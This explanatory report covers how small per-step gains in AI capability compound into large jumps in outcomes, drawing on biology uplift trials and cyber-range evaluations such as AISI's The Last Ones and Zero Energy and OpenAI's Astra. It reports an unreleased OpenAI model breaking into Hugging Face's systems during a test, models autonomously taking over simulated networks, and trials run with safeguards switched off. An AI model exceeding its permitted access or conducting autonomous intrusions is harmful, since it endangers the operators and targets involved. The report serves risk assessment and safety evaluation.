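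### Long jobs in experiments

Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025), in *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*, used the same arithmetic to argue that short tests understate progress. If errors are independent and final, the number of steps a model can complete with success rate s is

H = ln(s) / ln(p)

Raising a model's success rate on each step from 95.3 to 98.2 percent extends the job it can finish half the time from about 14 steps to about 38. Once the success rate per step is high, halving the error rate roughly doubles the length of job the model can finish. Job lengths can therefore keep doubling while the gains in accuracy on each step become too small to notice.

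Sinha and colleagues tested how models handle long tasks that require no planning or outside knowledge. They gave each model a list that paired common words with numbers. At every turn, the model received a word, looked up its number and added it to a running total. Almost all the models got the first turn right nearly every time, but even the best, Qwen3-32B, had less than a 50 percent chance of getting through 15 turns without a mistake. Larger models got through more turns, and the benefit of size showed no sign of shrinking, although the study compared at most four sizes in each model family.

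The errors were not independent. Accuracy fell as the task went on. When Sinha and colleagues planted mistakes in a model's earlier answers, the model made more new ones. Larger models had the same weakness, but models that reasoned before answering did not.

Sinha and colleagues also measured how many numbers a model could add in a single turn with at least 80 percent accuracy. GPT-5 could add 2,176, Claude Sonnet 4 could add 432, and models that answered without written reasoning could add no more than six. If errors were independent, GPT-5 would make one mistake in about 9,800 steps and Claude Sonnet 4 one in about 1,900, so both would score over 99.9 percent on a test of single steps. Sinha and colleagues caution that success on this artificial task is necessary but not sufficient for success on long real-world jobs.

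It is harder to tell how errors build up in real work. Ord (2025), in *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?*, proposed that an AI agent has a constant chance of failing for each minute that the task would take a person. If so, the tasks it completes 80 percent of the time should be about a third as long as those it completes 50 percent of the time. In METR's *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025), they were only a quarter to a sixth as long.

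Ord later concluded that the risk of failure probably falls as a task goes on. But *Within-task hazards of AI agents* (2026) points out that differences between tasks could produce the same pattern. If an agent fails quickly on some tasks and rarely on others, most of the attempts still running after an hour will be on tasks where it rarely fails. The failure rate then appears to fall even if it is constant within every task.

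### Whether the largest models keep their lead

Gundlach, Lynch and Thompson (2025), in *Meek Models Shall Inherit the Earth*, argue that diminishing returns will erode the advantage of the companies that spend most. They start from a standard estimate of how pretraining loss L falls with training computation C:

L = 1070 × C^(−0.155) + 1.7

Extra computation can't reduce the loss below 1.7. In one comparison, a developer always spends $1,000 on training, while a leader starts at the same level and increases its spending about 3.6-fold each year. Better hardware and methods make each dollar go nearly four times as far every year for both developers. The leader pulls ahead at first, but then both approach 1.7. With these figures, the gap in loss peaks at about 0.20 after three years and shrinks to about 0.09 after ten.

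Gundlach and colleagues account for multi-step tasks by raising a model's benchmark score to the power of the number of steps. The more steps a task has, the longer the leader's advantage lasts. Suppose the leader is at 6 in the table above and its rival is at 5. Their success rates differ by less than half a percentage point on a single step, by 8 points on a 20-step task and by 27 points on a 100-step task. If both keep improving at the same rate, even the 100-step gap eventually closes.

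Gundlach and colleagues found mixed evidence from real models. The gap in MMLU-Pro scores between the best model and the best cheap one had narrowed, but a comparison based on model size was inconclusive. They also assume that models learn to predict a fixed body of human text, and are unsure whether their argument holds for models that learn by trial and error or from data they generate themselves. They accept that models with almost the same overall loss can differ greatly in one skill, such as arithmetic, and that a small advantage can decide a contest. If they are right about the general trend, limiting training compute would not be enough to stop dangerous abilities from spreading.

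### When the world gives no partial credit

A jump in ability can be real even when it comes from all-or-nothing scoring. In a note on the dispute, Niroula cites Wei's point that exactness matters in arithmetic. Someone who asks for 250 plus 130 has little use for the answer 390, even though two of its three digits are correct.

The same applies to longer jobs, including some cyberattacks, that are worthless unless every step succeeds. When a small improvement at each step raises the success rate for the whole job from 38 to 70 percent, nearly twice as many jobs get finished. Schaeffer and colleagues can be right that the skill grew smoothly even though the outcome jumps.

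Other outcomes allow partial credit. A translation with one wrong word is usually still useful, and a programmer can repair the one function that a model got wrong. In these cases, a score that counts the correct parts describes the outcome better than exact match. The right score depends on whether unfinished or faulty work can still be used or repaired.

Capability scales have no natural unit, so it is hard to call a gain in capability large or small, as Lewis argues in *General capability* (2026). But people can count outcomes such as finished jobs or successful break-ins, so they can say that an outcome doubled from one release to the next without deciding how much more capable the new model was.

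### Smooth and predictable

A curve can look smooth once all the results are in and still have been impossible to predict. Wei made this point in *Common arguments regarding emergent abilities*, his reply to critics, stressing that it is hard to tell from smaller models' results which abilities larger models will have. Finding a smooth score afterwards doesn't solve this, because a forecaster needs to choose the score in advance and know what level of it makes an ability useful.

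*Scaling Laws Are Unreliable for Downstream Tasks* (Lourie, Hu and Cho, 2025) re-examined 46 tasks from an earlier study of how scores change with pretraining loss. Scores improved smoothly and predictably on only 18 of them (39 percent). On the others, scores jumped, got worse, changed direction, or were too noisy to show a clear trend. Details of the test also mattered. Scores on one set of commonsense questions rose steadily in one study but went up and down in another, which differed in several ways, including the number of answer choices.

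*Revisiting the Scaling Properties of Downstream Metrics in Large Language Model Training* (2025) reports that accuracy on several popular benchmarks can be predicted directly from the amount of computation used in training. This is useful for benchmarks on which models have already begun to improve, but it doesn't show that anyone can predict an ability before its first signs appear.

Even when success rates follow a perfect S-curve, low scores are little help in predicting the rest of the curve. Take two tasks with slope a = 1. One has a difficulty of 10 and a maximum success rate of 100 percent, and the other has a difficulty of 8.6 and a maximum of 25 percent. A model with capability 5 succeeds at each about 0.7 percent of the time. At capability 12, the success rates are 88 and 24 percent. No realistic number of tests at capability 5 would distinguish the two tasks.

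Pretraining loss is easier to predict, but predicting it still takes care. In *Small-Scale Experiments*, Lourie, Cho and colleagues (2026) could accurately predict the loss of larger models from small ones only after trying 256 combinations of training settings at each size. With four combinations, they found no usable trend. They also rely on earlier evidence that models trained on the same data to the same loss have the same capabilities, "even when those capabilities are hard to know in advance". Loss can therefore show that two models will have similar capabilities without showing what those capabilities are, which is a problem for any policy that uses loss to set limits.

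Developers can look for earlier signs. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) recommends using continuous scores where possible and searching for changes inside a model that precede the visible jump. Continuous scores could have revealed GPT-3's progress in arithmetic while its exact-match scores were still near zero. Internal changes might give little warning, because in Baherwani and colleagues' experiments the attention patterns changed at the same time as the ability appeared.

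## When people must carry out the work

Bottlenecks often arise when a task needs something a model can't supply, such as steady hands, a working laboratory or a patient who mentions the relevant symptoms.

### How a bottleneck limits an outcome

Suppose a job has two parts and both must succeed. A model completes its part with probability m, and a person completes the other with probability h. If the two are independent, the whole job succeeds with probability

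m × h

| Model's part | Whole job if the person succeeds 40% of the time | Whole job if the person succeeds 80% of the time |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 20% | 40% |
| 75% | 30% | 60% |
| 90% | 36% | 72% |
| 99% | 39.6% | 79.2% |
| 100% | 40% | 80% |

If the person succeeds at their part 40 percent of the time, the whole job can never succeed more often than that. Each percentage point added to the model's success rate also adds only 0.4 points to the job's. Improving the model from 90 to 99 percent therefore adds less than 4 points, while keeping the model at 90 percent and training the person to succeed 80 percent of the time adds 36.

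Steps that a model can't speed up also limit how much time it can save. Suppose a ten-week research project consists of four weeks of analysis and six weeks of waiting for cells to grow. A model that halves the analysis time saves two weeks. Instant analysis would save four, and no later model could save more, because the cells would still take six weeks to grow. Computer scientists call this limit Amdahl's law.

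A better model can still help even if it doesn't speed up the slowest step. A laboratory with room for ten experiments a month will run ten whichever model it uses, but a better model might suggest ten from which the researchers would learn more, a gain that the number of experiments wouldn't reflect.

A model can also ease a bottleneck by explaining things better. *Large Language Models Can Explain Experts Better Than Experts Themselves* (2026) describes two studies in which models inferred experts' unwritten know-how from their conversations. In the first, guidance based on this know-how improved responses more than guidance based on the experts' own explanations. In the second, the inferred know-how helped novices respond better. The skill was verbal, so this is only weak evidence about manual skills.

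Another way is to automate the work people do. Sisson (2026), in *Robots run the experiments. Grad students fix them from bed*, describes laboratories where machines run experiments around the clock, in fields from battery chemistry to cancer therapies. As the title suggests, people still have to fix the machines when they break down.

Removing a bottleneck can make earlier progress show up in outcomes all at once. Suppose a model's success rate on its part of a job rises from 75 to 99 percent while the person's stays at 40 percent. The success rate for the whole job rises only from 30 to about 40 percent. If a new machine then takes over the person's part and succeeds 95 percent of the time, the rate for the whole job jumps to 94 percent. Anyone who watched only the outcome would see this sudden jump even though there was no new model.

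### Medical advice

In medicine, good answers can fail to reach the person who needs them. Bean, Payne and colleagues ran a randomised trial with 1,298 UK adults, described in *Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public*. Doctors wrote ten scenarios, such as a student who gets a sudden, severe headache on a night out. Participants had to name the conditions that might be responsible and choose what to do, on a five-point scale from staying at home to calling an ambulance. Three groups each used a different model (GPT-4o, Llama 3 or Command R+), and a control group used whatever they would normally use at home, mostly internet searches.

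Models given the full scenarios directly named at least one relevant condition in 94.9 percent of cases. People using the same models did so in fewer than 34.5 percent. The control group had 1.76 times the odds of naming a relevant condition compared with people using models (95 percent interval 1.45 to 2.13). Models alone chose the right course of action 56.3 percent of the time. People chose it about 43 percent of the time, and having a model made no significant difference.

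The transcripts show that information got lost both when people described their symptoms and when they used the models' suggestions. The models mentioned a relevant condition in only 66 to 73 percent of conversations, and when they missed it, the reason was often that people had left out important symptoms. In 16 of the 30 conversations that Bean and colleagues read closely, the first message was incomplete, and the person added more later in only seven of those. Roughly half of the people who saw a relevant condition left it out of their answer. It was not easy to spot, since about two-thirds of the conditions that the models suggested were wrong.

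If these losses stayed the same, a model with perfect medical knowledge would hardly have improved the users' results. Raising the models' 94.9 percent to 100 would raise the users' 34.5 percent to about 36. But a model could also reduce the losses by asking about missing symptoms and giving one clear recommendation. A test that gives the model the whole scenario doesn't measure this capability. The models in the trial date from 2024, so the trial is better evidence of where advice can go wrong than of how much a 2026 model would help.

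Replacing the human participants with simulated ones doesn't solve the measurement problem. When Bean and colleagues had a model play the patient, scores were higher than those with real people and only weakly related to them. Even experts may not use a model well. Bean and colleagues cite an experiment in which physicians with a model did only marginally better at diagnosis than physicians without one, and both groups did worse than the model alone.

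### Software and science

Programmers can use a model's code immediately, but somebody still has to decide what to build, review the code and test it before a release, and any of these steps could be the bottleneck. Suppose a model lets a team write code three times as fast, but its reviewers, who were already fully occupied, can check only 30 percent more. If all code needs a review, the team can release at most about 30 percent more software, and the rest of the new code has to wait. Even if the team released three times as much software, people might not use it three times as much, because their time is limited.

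A better model made a large difference to people doing a narrower programming task. In METR's *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026), participants had eight hours of their own working time to speed up a script that gives an AI model further training. METR randomly assigned them either Claude Opus 4.6 or the newer Claude Fable 5. The Fable 5 users needed about 4.4 hours to match what the Opus 4.6 users achieved in eight, a 1.8-fold speedup. This was a pilot, so the exact figure may not hold up. People can test a faster script by running it, without having to persuade customers or grow cells. When a task involves so little beyond the model's part, people should keep benefiting from better models for longer.

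In *Why AI is speeding up scientific research but not lab experiments*, Hall describes a report by Google, Google DeepMind and MIT, which found that researchers use AI a great deal but that it helps them less in the laboratory.

If ideas become easy to generate while experiments stay expensive, testing and checking should become the bottleneck, and untested ideas should pile up. Knowing which idea to test first would then become more valuable.

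Models are not yet very good at that choice. *LabBench* (Reilly, Damon and McKinnon, 2026) tested them on 20 tasks that the start-up Gamow Labs built from real records of drug discovery and genomics research. The model saw everything the laboratory knew at a certain point and had to commit to the next step. Graders compared its answer with the laboratory's decision, using 20 to 22 yes-or-no criteria. The best two models, GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 5.5, each met about 41 percent of them. The models interpreted earlier experiments well, and one-sentence hints were enough to show that they had the relevant knowledge. A laboratory's decision isn't always the best one, so some of the unmet criteria may reflect reasonable disagreement.

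### Novices in the laboratory

The gap between giving good advice and carrying it out is especially wide in biology. According to METR (2026), OpenAI's o3 model outperformed 94 percent of virology experts on troubleshooting questions in their own specialities. How much biological risk a model adds depends heavily on whether that knowledge lets a beginner do anything new at a laboratory bench, which these questions did not test.

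AI models help novices a lot with biology tasks done on a computer. *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (2026) reports that access to models multiplied novices' odds of answering biology questions correctly by 4.16 (95 percent interval 2.63 to 6.87), raising their accuracy from about 5 percent to over 17 percent. On a difficult virology test, people with only the internet scored 5 percent, while people who also had models scored 28 percent.

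The largest trial with real cells and equipment found nothing comparable. Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, who worked mostly at Active Site, a nonprofit that studies AI and biology, reported it in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (2026). The trial is probably the long laboratory study that Anthropic has said it supported. Between June and August 2025, 153 people with little laboratory experience, most of them undergraduates, spent up to 39 four-hour sessions trying to complete a set of basic tasks. Three core tasks together stood in for making a virus from its genetic sequence, although nobody worked with anything dangerous.

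All participants had a fully equipped laboratory and a description of each goal, but no instructions. Hong and colleagues randomly assigned 76 of them to use only the internet. The other 77 could also use the leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, with the filters against biological misuse switched off.

Four of the 77 people with models completed all three core tasks (5.2 percent), compared with five of the 76 without (6.6 percent). The ratio between the two rates is 0.79, with a 95 percent interval from 0.24 to 2.62. If the true success rate without models is 6.6 percent, that interval corresponds to a rate with models of between 1.6 and 17 percent. There were too few successes to determine whether the models hindered people or helped them a lot.

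Measures of partial progress were more favourable to the models. In the easiest core task, growing human cells, 69 percent of people with models succeeded and 55 percent of those without, a difference just short of statistical significance. People with models also succeeded about six days sooner. Hong and colleagues tracked 22 steps across the four main tasks, and on 21 of them a larger share of people with models got through. An analysis that pooled all the tasks estimated that models multiplied the success rate on a typical task by 1.42, with a 95 percent interval from 0.74 to 2.62 and an 86 percent chance that the effect was positive. Hong and colleagues chose that analysis after seeing how few people had finished, so it deserves somewhat less weight than the main result.

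More of the model group than the comparison group got partway, but no more of them finished. We would expect this if models help a little with each of a job's many steps but some other obstacle stops most people before the end. But only nine people finished in total, so luck could also have hidden a real difference.

The lack of a large effect surprised people who study these risks. For *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*, Parry, Williams and colleagues had asked 77 forecasters, biosecurity experts and virologists what the trial would find. The median prediction was 12 percent success without models and 27 percent with them. Virologists predicted 30 and 40 percent and were the furthest off, perhaps because they had forgotten how hard their work is for a beginner.

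The results of a much smaller pilot leaned the other way. In *Measuring skill-based uplift from AI in a real biological laboratory*, Romero-Severson, Harvey and colleagues (2025) asked ten employees of Los Alamos National Laboratory with no laboratory experience to make bacteria produce a harmless protein. Three of the five people with OpenAI's o1 model succeeded on the first attempt, compared with one of the five with only the internet. Chance alone would produce a gap at least that large in the model's favour about a quarter of the time. Staff also helped people who got stuck, which makes the result harder to interpret.

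The pilot is more useful for what Romero-Severson and colleagues saw people do. An earlier model that could handle speech and video kept telling volunteers to press a red button on machines that had none. The o1 model didn't do this, but some people found its answers so long that reading them slowed the experiment.

### Trials on paper

In most trials run by AI developers, people write a plan but do no laboratory work. The Future of Life Institute's *Human uplift trials* (2025) describes one by Anthropic, in which groups of eight to ten people had up to two days to draft a plan for acquiring a biological weapon. One group had only the internet, and another also had Claude without its safeguards. The consultancy Deloitte graded the plans. As of July 2025, the institute listed no such trial for the other six developers it compared, although OpenAI had published a related experiment in 2024.

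In OpenAI's experiment, 50 biologists with doctorates and 50 students worked on written tasks about biological threats, with or without GPT-4. On a ten-point scale, access to the model raised the experts' accuracy by 0.88 points and the students' by 0.25. Neither gain was statistically significant.

Anthropic has since run a trial in which trained biologists wrote a detailed virology procedure with help from Claude Mythos Preview. *Section 2*, an online summary of the results, reports an average of 4.3 critical failures per procedure, compared with 6.6 for the earlier Claude Opus 4.6 and 5.6 for Claude Opus 4.5, which is older still. Since Opus 4.6 did worse than the model it replaced, differences of this size may be partly noise. Nobody produced a complete procedure with Mythos Preview.

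A count of critical failures can fall for a long time before the outcome moves. If failures occur independently and at random, and a procedure contains k of them on average, the chance that it contains none is

exp(−k)

That gives a chance of about 0.1 percent at 6.6 failures, 1.4 percent at 4.3, 14 percent at two and 37 percent at one. These figures only illustrate the pattern, because real mistakes are not independent and a person may notice and fix some at the bench. But they show why Anthropic's trial could find clear progress while the number of usable procedures stayed at zero. They also suggest that the next few improvements could matter more than the earlier ones. Even a flawless written procedure would need someone able to carry it out.

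### Is hands-on skill the limit?

Biologists use the term *tacit knowledge* for skills and intuitions that are hard to write down. Olvera argues in *Tacit Knowledge* that laboratory skill, including the muscle memory that delicate procedures require, comes from practice and mentorship. A model trained on text has had no such practice, and on this view people can't learn the skill by reading its advice. If that is right, the uplift that novices get from AI will level off well before they can make a weapon, and more capable models will do little to change that.

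Hong and colleagues' trial fits this view. Participants in both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any single model, perhaps because keeping cells uncontaminated and judging whether they look healthy are easier to show than to describe. People who used the models more heavily did no better at growing cells than people who used them less. The trial also removed obstacles that anyone working alone would face, since the organisers supplied the laboratory and materials and split the work into separate tasks.

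But some of the failures that the trial attributed to people's lab work may have come from the models' mistakes. In *Why didn’t LLMs uplift novices in the lab?* (November 2026), Rodriguez, Mak and Admans re-examined the chat transcripts and laboratory notebooks from one core task, which began with a planning step that needed only a computer and then moved to the bench. The original analysis counted 56 of the 60 people who ordered materials as having chosen correctly. Only 12 went on to succeed, so the bench work looked like the main obstacle.

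Rodriguez and colleagues found something different in the notebooks. Many people had ordered the right materials along with wrong ones and then used the wrong ones, often after bad advice from a model. Only 29 of the 60 had a plan that could have worked, and 12 of those 29 (41 percent) succeeded. So planning and bench work contributed about equally to the failures. If all 60 had started with a workable plan and the same 41 percent had succeeded, about 25 people would have finished the task.

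That estimate is probably too high, because the people who found a workable plan may also have been more careful in the lab. Most people with a workable plan still failed, so something besides the models' advice also limited success. Rodriguez and colleagues report that models from 2026 no longer make the planning mistakes and handle badly worded questions better. They suggest that future trials with more advanced models could find more uplift.

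Jia, Chandler Bostock and Mak, in *The Myth of the “Tacit Knowledge” Barrier* (October 2026), go further and argue that inexperience offers little protection. They think the term "tacit knowledge" groups together skills that take very different lengths of time to learn. A beginner can learn simple manual techniques in days with a supervisor or weeks without one, whereas diagnosing a failure that nobody has documented takes years of experience. US universities awarded about 131,500 degrees in biology and related sciences in 2022, so basic laboratory skill is not rare. Jia and colleagues accept that expert judgement is a real barrier, but they deny that every dangerous project needs it.

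Of the internet-only participants, 55 percent managed to grow cells, which supports their point because the trial's designers had expected novices to find this task hard. But if people can learn such skills from videos, models add little by teaching them. If basic skills were widespread, the risk would be higher even without models, and models would matter mainly for the planning and judgement that videos don't supply.

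Brent and McKelvey (2025), in *Contemporary Foundation AI Models Increase Biological Weapons Risk*, concluded from examples of models' answers that models could already guide motivated users in developing biological weapons. That conclusion goes beyond the laboratory evidence. Models can offer good guidance, as the examples show, but many people in the wet-lab trial failed to get it from a model or failed to carry it out.

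### Old models and small samples

The Active Site trial also had the problem Anthropic described, that newer models arrive before a laboratory study ends. Four new frontier models came out during the trial, according to one of its co-authors, writing for METR. The trial took a team of four more than a year and cost $1.9 million, which is comparable to the cost of building a leading biology benchmark. The co-author proposes running such trials about twice a year to check what quicker tests mean, while developers prepare safeguards in advance.

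More trials would help only if they were large enough. The Active Site trial was designed for expected success rates of about 19 percent without models and 40 percent with them. The observed rates were much lower, so the trial had only about a 36 percent chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success and a 73 percent chance of detecting a tripling. Even if models had doubled people's odds, the trial would probably not have found a significant effect.

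Still, the trial's pooled estimate makes it unlikely that models from mid-2025 raised novices' success on a typical task more than 2.6-fold. This counts against any prediction of a tenfold effect based on the benchmark scores. The effect could be larger with later models, or for people with better tools and more training in using them.

How worrying uplift is depends on the other obstacles between a laboratory skill and a disaster. Parry and colleagues asked their forecasters how likely it was that people would cause an outbreak in 2028 that killed at least 100,000 people or did $1 trillion in damage. The median answer was 0.3 percent at first and 0.2 percent once the forecasters knew the trial's results. When they imagined a later trial in which 25 percent of people succeeded with models and 5 percent without, the median rose to 0.7 percent.

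So a fivefold gain in novices' success would roughly double the forecasters' estimate of the risk. The risk may rise less than the success rate partly because the question also counted outbreaks from accidents at established laboratories, which help for novices would hardly affect. Materials, motive and the many steps that the trial left out could account for the rest of the difference. These estimates are judgements about a very rare event, and nobody can check them against experience. But doubling such a severe risk would be serious, even if most novices using models still failed.

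### Why experts may be different

Experts already have the manual skills that novices lack, so better advice should help them more. In terms of the two-part job, h is higher, so each improvement in the model has a larger effect. OpenAI's 2024 experiment offers weak evidence for this, since the experts gained more than the students, but neither gain was statistically significant. Trained people can also recognise a wrong answer and ask a better question, which many of the novices in the wet-lab trial couldn't do.

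Experts, on the other hand, need less help with ordinary procedures. They would benefit most from a model that could improve a method, work out why something unexpectedly failed or choose a promising approach to a new problem. Jia and colleagues estimate that people take months to years to learn how to adapt procedures well. Models are making progress on some of these tasks. OpenAI and the biosecurity start-up Red Queen Bio had GPT-5 improve a routine laboratory procedure over several rounds of experiments, and it introduced a new mechanism.

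Models are still weak at judgement. *BenchBench-Protocol* (2026), a test based on real laboratory procedures, shows that they are better at reasoning from evidence to a conclusion than at guessing which approach an expert would consider best. This is consistent with their low LabBench scores for choosing the next experiment. Because this limit is in the model itself, the next release could change it, but would not fix a shortage of skilled people.

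In its *System Card* (2026) for Claude Mythos 5.1, Anthropic similarly judged, with some uncertainty, that the model could meaningfully help people with basic training make known weapons but could not replace the rare experts needed to develop new ones. In an outside review, MCNAIR objects that the judgement about experts may rest on tests with fewer than ten of them, only three of whom assessed chemical weapons. A sample that small could easily miss a specialist who would have got much more out of the model.

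A laboratory trial with experts would provide better evidence but be harder to run. According to METR's account of the novice trial, skilled teams are difficult to recruit, and success at original research is harder to define than success at a known procedure. Such a trial would also need closer oversight because it might produce dangerous new knowledge.

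## Cyberattacks that need every step to succeed

Someone following a model's laboratory advice still has to do the work by hand, but a model can do most of a cyberattack itself because nearly every step happens on a computer. It can also start again immediately after a failure. To succeed, though, the attacker has to enter the network, learn its layout, take over one machine after another and reach the data or controls they want. An attack that completes 25 of 30 steps still fails, so skill can rise gradually while successful attacks stay at zero and then become common.

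### Steps completed and attacks finished

The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) tests models on cyber ranges, which are simulated networks with weaknesses to find. One range, The Last Ones, imitates a company network of about 20 machines. A complete takeover needs 32 steps and would take a human expert an estimated 20 hours. The model starts with access to the network, which nobody defends. According to AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities*, Claude Opus 4.6 completed 16 steps on average and never reached the end. Claude Mythos Preview averaged 22 steps and took over the whole network in 3 of 10 attempts.

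Mythos Preview got a little over a third further than Opus 4.6 on the first measure. On the second, it completed an attack that no earlier model had ever finished, succeeding in almost a third of its attempts.

The attempts behind this average were also uneven. The three complete takeovers account for 96 of the roughly 220 steps that Mythos Preview completed, so its other seven attempts averaged about 18 steps, not much more than Opus 4.6. Most of the rise in the average came from the three complete takeovers. We would expect this if a few hard steps stop most attempts and the steps after them are easier. AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* describes one such obstacle. GLM-5.2, a model whose weights anyone can download, did about as well as Opus 4.6 up to step 11 and then got stuck. AISI can't tell whether models get stuck because they lack a particular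 hacking skill or because they lose track of a long plan.

With ten attempts per model, luck could explain some of the gap. If Opus 4.6 and Mythos Preview were equally good and three of their 20 attempts succeeded, all three successes would be Mythos Preview's about one time in ten. But luck is a poor explanation for the results of a later version of Mythos Preview. AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* reports that this version finished The Last Ones in 6 of 10 attempts. It was also the first model to finish a second range, Cooling Tower, succeeding in 3 of 10 attempts.

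Scores on short tasks changed much less. Digital Watch's *GPT-5.5 ranks among strongest models in UK cyber evaluation* gives AISI's results on expert-level tasks that each test a single skill. GPT-5.4 passed 52.4 percent, Mythos Preview 68.6 percent and GPT-5.5 71.4 percent. GPT-5.4 never finished The Last Ones, while GPT-5.5 finished it in 2 of 10 attempts at first and 3 of 10 in AISI's later count. Mythos Preview also finished it sometimes. Both models scored less than 20 points above GPT-5.4 on the single-skill tasks, but we would expect gains of that size to have a larger effect on long attacks, because the chances of completing each step multiply.

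### The effect of a larger computing budget

Whether a model finishes the chain also depends on how many tokens the tester allows. According to AISI's *More compute, more capability*, no model completed The Last Ones with fewer than 30 million tokens, and Mythos Preview was still making progress at the 100 million limit. A tester who stopped every attempt at 10 million tokens would have recorded no takeovers and might have concluded that the danger was far off.

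Larger token budgets help with single tasks too. Models solved about 8 percent of AISI's short cyber tasks only when they had at least 10 million tokens. AISI also estimates time horizons for cyber tasks, using an 80 percent success rate instead of METR's 50 percent. For the best models, raising the budget from 2.5 million to 50 million tokens lengthened the time horizon from about 2 hours to about 14. The larger budget also made the growth trend in time horizons over the previous year about 60 percent steeper, because newer models make better use of the extra tokens.

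Even with a limit of 2.5 million tokens, success rates on the short tasks are approaching 100%. On every attempt, Mythos Preview solved all six tasks that take an expert more than eight hours. AISI keeps the limit, which attackers have no reason to follow, partly because success rates without it are too high to estimate a time horizon.

### Cheap repetition

An attempt on The Last Ones with 100 million tokens cost about $85 using Opus 4.5 or Opus 4.6, by AISI's estimate. That makes failure cheap. If each attempt succeeds with probability s, independently of the others, the chance of at least one success in k attempts is

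1 − (1 − s)ᵏ

| Success rate per attempt | At least one success in 10 attempts | Average cost per success at $85 an attempt |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 10% | $8,500 |
| 10% | 65% | $850 |
| 30% | 97% | $283 |
| 60% | 99.99% | $142 |

For an attacker who can make ten attempts, raising the success rate per attempt from zero to 30 percent accounts for almost all of the gain in the chance that at least one succeeds. Raising it from 30 to 60 percent hardly matters, except that it saves money. As capability grows, the chance of at least one success therefore rises and levels off earlier than the success rate per attempt.

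It also makes weaker models more dangerous than their average results suggest. In July 2026, AISI and its US counterpart, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), tested Kimi K3, a model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI. Their *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) places it well below the leading models. But TechInformed reports that Kimi K3 took over The Last Ones in one of ten attempts. Moonshot later released the model's weights.

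Real attempts are not independent. A model that misses the only way into a network may miss it every time, and a failed attempt can alert the network's defenders. But attackers with no particular target in mind can try a different network each time.

### OpenAI's Astra

OpenAI's frontier safety framework, the Preparedness Framework, has two thresholds for cyber capability. The lower one, High, covers models that remove obstacles to carrying out cyberattacks on a large scale. In February 2026, OpenAI released the first model it treated as High.

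A model can reach the upper threshold, Critical, in two ways. One is to find previously unknown flaws of every severity in "many hardened real-world critical systems" (those with extra layers of protection) and write working exploits (code that takes advantage of the flaws) without human help. The other is to devise a new kind of attack on hardened targets and carry it out from start to finish, given only a general goal. Only the second requires the model to complete every step of an attack.

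On 7 August 2026, OpenAI warned in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* that it could not rule out Critical capability in Astra, a model it was still developing. It paused any internal work with Astra that did not yet meet stricter security rules and began monitoring all use of Astra as an agent.

OpenAI had already slowed its training because a different unreleased OpenAI model had broken into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, during a test. It paused reinforcement learning, or training by trial and error, on its latest models for two weeks. *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (OpenAI, 2026) reported on 18 August that the company's largest planned reinforcement learning run was still on hold. New monitoring added about 20 percent to the computing power needed for the work it covered. *OpenAI is rewriting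 its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* (Constantin, 2026) attributes the company's decision to rewrite its framework to these two events.

OpenAI restarted the large run on 28 August. On 1 September, it announced in *Path to Astra* (2026) that Astra had reached Critical, the first of its models to do so. It released the model two days later as GPT-6 Astra, at first giving only a small group of testers access to the most advanced cyber capabilities.

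### The evidence for Critical

Benchmarks alone could not show whether Astra had reached the threshold. According to OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), the company retired two tests it had used for the High level because models had saturated them. On ExploitBench, which gives partial credit for each stage of turning a known flaw into an exploit, Astra scored 100 percent even at its lowest reasoning setting. Memory may explain part of that score, because in one task Astra failed to exploit the flaw it was given, then succeeded with another that it remembered. OpenAI therefore built a new version of the test from 20 flaws that became public after Astra's training data ended. On this version, Astra did much better than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, and discovered and used two flaws that nobody had reported.

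OpenAI's tests against real products are stronger evidence. Its experts supervised Astra for safety but gave it no ideas, and Astra could divide the work among up to 64 subagents. After 29 hours it had a working attack on a widely used browser, but the experts found that the browser version it had attacked lacked some of the public release's protections. Astra adapted the attack to the public release in another 12 hours. In a separate test, it went from an ordinary account to full control of a hardened operating system within 12 hours.

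These results fit the first condition better than the second, and two products are not obviously "many" systems. OpenAI also had outside evidence from Irregular, a company that tests AI models for cyber risks. Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* describes previously unknown flaws that the model found in a database, a browser component and a mobile phone, but Irregular saw no successful attack on a fully hardened target. The two companies used different targets and may have used different amounts of computing power, so both findings could be right. OpenAI still had to judge how many systems count as "many" and how much protection makes a system hardened.

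### A jump or the end of a climb?

The same release looks like a leap, a small step or no progress at all, depending on the test.

| Test | Tester | GPT-5.6 Sol | GPT-6 Astra |
|---|---|---|---|
| Short network-attack tasks | Irregular | 94% | 100% |
| Short tasks on finding and exploiting flaws | Irregular | 85% | 100% |
| Avoiding detection | Irregular | 51% | 52% |
| Multi-stage attack scenarios | Irregular | 27% | 59% |
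| Attacks on real software and hardware | Irregular | 34 of 226 | 86 of 226 |
| Hardest level of those attacks | Irregular | 0 of 7 | 0 of 7 |
| Mostly unknown flaws in software components | OpenAI | 1 of 22 | 10 of 22 |
| Zero Energy (full takeover) | AISI | never | every completed run |

Zero Energy is AISI's hardest range. It has stronger security than The Last Ones, and its designers did not plant a way in. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) reports that GPT-5.6 Sol failed every attempt, while both Astra models succeeded in every run they completed. GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in all 12 of its runs, the fastest of which took 5 hours 18 minutes and cost about $50. Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026) notes that a setup error gave the model a head start and that no security team was watching. AISI had also switched off the models' cyber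 safeguards.

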